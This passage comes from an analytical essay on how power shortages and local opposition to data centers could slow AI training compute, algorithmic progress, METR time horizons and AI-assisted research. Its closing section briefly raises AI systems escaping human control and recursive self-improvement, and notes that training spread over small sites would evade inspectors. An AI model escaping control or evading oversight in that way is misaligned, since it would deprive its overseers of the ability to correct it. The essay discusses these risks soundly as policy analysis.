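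The researchers also estimated that data centers' growth caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs across the four grids in 2025, of which the data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion, with the heaviest burden on poorer and rural households. The split depends on how much of each shared line or substation the researchers attribute to data centers. Even if the estimate is right, the companies could easily afford the remaining $5.13 billion, which is less than 1% of the $770 billion that the five largest are on course to spend in 2026.

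Paying more wouldn't end the opposition, because residents also object to noise, pollution, water use and AI itself. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites a count of 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 4 GW if the total includes chips, at $30 billion per gigawatt, or 13 GW if it doesn't, at $10 billion per gigawatt. Even 4 GW is significant for a country adding 14 to 21 GW a year.

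Most of these projects are probably not lost for good. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opposition mainly stops proposals that have no equipment, power or customer. Large developers hold land in several places, and when they expect to lose a vote, they often withdraw and apply where there is less opposition. The early moratoria also had little effect. Four Indiana counties that adopted them had no data centers, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned.

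That analysis dates from June, before New York's moratorium and the November votes. Opposition has since broadened, and each refusal adds months to a developer's search for a site. This should mainly affect sites due from 2028 onward, since projects already under construction are harder to stop. But a frontier developer needs only a few willing counties, and opponents can't easily use local votes to block it in all of them.

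American developers could not avoid a federal ban by moving to another state, so they would have to build their next large clusters abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on data centers of more than 20 MW, about a fiftieth the size of the largest sites. Their bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and any new version would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

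## Whether capabilities keep growing when compute grows more slowly

Training compute would keep growing even if a power shortage were permanent, though more slowly, because developers could keep installing better chips. It is harder to say how much the slowdown would hold back AI capabilities, because better training methods also improve models, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces those methods.

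### From gigawatts to years

The table shows how long training compute takes to multiply in three cases.

| Power for the largest run | Growth in compute per year | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly doubles each year | 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Grows 30% a year | 1.8-fold | 3.8 years | 7.7 years | 11.5 years |
| Frozen | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |

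A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore takes about 3, 8 or 14 years. This increase is slightly larger than the step from Llama 3.1 405B to a 100-day run on a gigawatt of the chips OpenAI had in 2025.

All three cases assume that chips do 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, that owners keep replacing old chips, and that utilization and the training run's share of the power stay constant. The 4-fold case continues the past trend, in which power slightly more than doubled each year and runs got longer. If power exactly doubled each year and runs stayed the same length, compute would grow 2.8-fold a year, and the hundredfold increase would take 4.5 years.

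The two slower cases assume that training runs don't get longer. A developer whose power supply stopped growing could extend its runs from 100 days to 400, which would save four of the 14 years, but it could do this only once. If chips improved by 26% a year instead of 40%, the 14 years would become 20 and the 8 years would become 9.

A complete halt in power growth is an extreme case, since developers have tens of gigawatts of generators on order. If the largest site's power grows about 1.5-fold a year, as the sites planned through May 2028 suggest, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take about six years, three years longer than if the current trend continued.

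### What more compute buys

A well-known scaling law, the Chinchilla formula, gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. DeepMind researchers fitted it in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

More compute can't remove the 1.69 in the loss, which reflects how unpredictable text is. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30%, if the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text. Slower growth in compute delays these gains but doesn't end them. The next 30% cut would take 1.7 years if compute keeps growing on trend and 6.8 years if power stops growing.

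### Algorithms that need less compute

Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. They measure this algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) uses more than 200 results on two text benchmarks from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in models than better algorithms did.

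*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but the confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. With training compute growing 4-fold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If the power supply stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow almost 5-fold a year.

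But algorithms may not keep improving at that rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some of the best ideas save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found, partly by extrapolation, that two such ideas could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was the Chinchilla researchers' advice to train on more text for a given model size. If so, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from larger training runs rather than from new discoveries.

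*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by examining algorithms case by case. Some helped at any scale, but the most important ones tended to depend on compute. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would probably concentrate on those that work at any scale, which they can also test in small runs.

The next table shows how much this dispute matters. It gives the growth rate of effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, as a share of the trend rate.

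| Power for the largest run | If algorithms improve as fast as before | If algorithms slow down in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly doubles each year | 100% | 100% |
| Grows 30% a year | 70% | 43% |
| Frozen | 60% | 24% |

The truth is probably between the two columns, because some improvements don't depend on scale and many experiments are small.

### A forecast of AI under a compute slowdown

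Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a model can't necessarily do every kind of two-hour work, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

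From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues explain this with a model in which the horizon depends on effective compute and algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. Over time, the model settles into a simple relation between growth rates:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

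Here *e* is the effect of training compute on the time horizon when algorithms stay the same, and *r* is the effect of experimental compute on algorithms. The researchers put *e* at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in both training and experimental compute eventually makes the time horizon almost eight times as long. If compute grows at half the rate, the time horizon also grows at half the rate.

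They tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share the same algorithms. A single value of *e* explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how much text each model was trained on. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and gains showed signs of tapering off in the largest models.

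The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by The Information. The plans imply that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% on those tasks would take seven years longer than if the past trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If gains taper off with scale, the delays would be much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

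That slowdown comes from spending, but a power limit with the same effect on compute would cause the same delay in the model.

### Progress since the forecast

The dates in that forecast already look too late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurement, in which time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A working month is about 170 hours, so at this pace AI would complete month-long tasks half the time around September 2027, well before even the forecast's no-slowdown date of 2029.

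The faster pace also casts doubt on the model's central assumption. If the time horizon grew only in proportion to compute, cutting its doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would have required compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Nothing in the public data on chips or power suggests that compute grew that fast. Something else must have contributed, such as better training methods or research by AI.

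Reinforcement learning may explain part of the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. But if the forecast is right about the cause, some of the acceleration came from moving compute to a more productive use, which developers can't keep doing.

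Suppose the proportional rule held from now on, starting from the 3.6-month doubling time. If power grew 30% a year, time horizons would double about every eight months, close to their pace before 2025. If power stopped growing, they would double every 15 months.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their absolute values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

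However, doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Models therefore needed little improvement to go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, so some of the earlier growth in time horizons overstates their progress. This doesn't explain the latest growth, because the best models' time horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes.

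Results on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may therefore be further from doing research unaided than a 27-hour horizon suggests, even though it is improving quickly.

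### Using a fixed supply of power

A developer whose power supply has stopped growing could still increase its research compute by using chips that now serve customers. Based on recent spending, ending all service to customers would raise Anthropic's research compute by less than half and roughly double OpenAI's. Either company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

Moving compute from experiments to the final run looks more promising. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. Raising that to half would make the largest run five times as big and cut compute for experiments by 44%. With *r* at 0.95, the cut would eventually leave algorithms at 57% of the level they would otherwise have reached, so effective compute would end up 2.9 times as high, about the same gain as three years of better chips.

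Developers haven't done this, which suggests that experiments are worth more than the formula implies. Experiments also reduce the risk of wasting an expensive run on a bad design.

A developer could instead get more research out of the compute it has. Its staff could favor methods that they can test in small runs, or have AI agents design experiments, write the code and stop unpromising tests early. The agents use power that could otherwise run experiments, but using them still makes sense if better-chosen experiments save more compute than the agents use.

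### Can research by AI replace compute?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models.

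Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this effect. She reasons that algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so doubling overall progress requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both research labor and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

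These figures suggest that labor can replace some compute, but at a poor rate. Whitfill and colleagues' model, extended to include research labor, gives a rough estimate of how much labor would make up the remaining shortfall. If power stopped growing, labor would have to grow about nine times as much each year as it otherwise would to keep effective compute on its old trend. This assumes that labor matters about twice as much as compute for experiments. With Cotra's equal weights, the figure is 26 times. If power grew 30% a year, the range would be 5 to 12 times.

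Cotra's tenfold gain is close to the lowest requirement if the power supply stops growing, but AI would have to repeat that gain every year. The formula also overstates how much AI could help, because it assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. In practice, researchers need chips to test their ideas, however many researchers there are.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more optimistic that AI could drive progress without more compute. On a strict bottleneck view, more labor achieves little unless compute growth also speeds up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling at Anthropic rules this view out, since labor growth sped up and compute growth didn't. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if the best algorithms appear only at larger scales, and says it is uncertain how progress would go under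 fixed compute.

That argument depends on how much compute Anthropic's researchers had for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of their joint effect, and AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company may not have been able to expand its experiments that much.

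Data on how Anthropic divides its compute could help settle whether capabilities keep growing when compute grows more slowly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report such figures. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

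The acceleration also happened while the industry's compute was growing quickly. Nobody has yet seen what AI systems can do as researchers at a frontier company whose compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. Research by AI will probably offset part of the effect of a power shortage, but the evidence doesn't show that it could offset all of it for long.

### What a slowdown would mean for catastrophic risk

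Some researchers fear that AI systems will become able to escape human control, or to help someone kill large numbers of people, before anyone knows how to prevent either. If they are right, slower progress could help by leaving more time for safety research, testing and regulation.

A power shortage would provide some of that time, but developers could use it to catch up with their rivals. They would have more reason to automate AI research, the kind of work many safety researchers worry about most, because better algorithms would be one of the few ways left to get ahead.

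The extra time could also end suddenly. Suppose a developer spent three years limited to 1 GW and then opened an 8 GW campus. Its largest training run could grow eightfold at once, an increase that takes 18 months on the current trend. The developer would also have three years of new algorithms that it had never tried at that scale, so its next model could improve on the last by much more than safety testers were used to.

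Horton treats an agreed slowdown and an accidental one as separate scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development. Governments or companies that agree to a pause can decide what it covers, including experiments, and which safety results would end it. A power shortage ends when the turbines and transformers arrive, whether or not the safety problems have been solved. It also affects only developers who are short of power, so an American shortage would not slow a Chinese company that had enough chips.

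A slowdown caused by an electricity shortage has the advantage that developers can't evade it, as they could a promise to stop training, because they can't run chips without power. But the shortage could make a later agreement harder to enforce if it leads developers to spread training runs over dozens of smaller sites. Those runs would be much harder for inspectors to find than a gigawatt campus, which is visible in satellite images.

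A more basic objection is that existing compute may already be enough to build dangerous systems. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little human help, less than a year away. The largest sites due in 2027 are already under construction, so a power limit that took effect in 2028 would come too late.

Better algorithms would also let smaller developers catch up. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold, a run that needs 1 GW today would need only about 9 MW in three years. A shortage of gigawatt sites would then do little to stop other developers from reaching the same capability.

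The main objection to these extrapolations is that they rely on tasks with clear answers, while AI still struggles with the judgment that research requires. If the best methods work only at large scale, they would also save smaller developers much less compute. A dangerous system might then need far more compute than anyone has now, and a power limit would delay it significantly. Compared with the trend, power growth of 30% a year would delay a system that needed ten times the compute of today's largest run by about two years, and one that needed a hundred times as much by more than four years.
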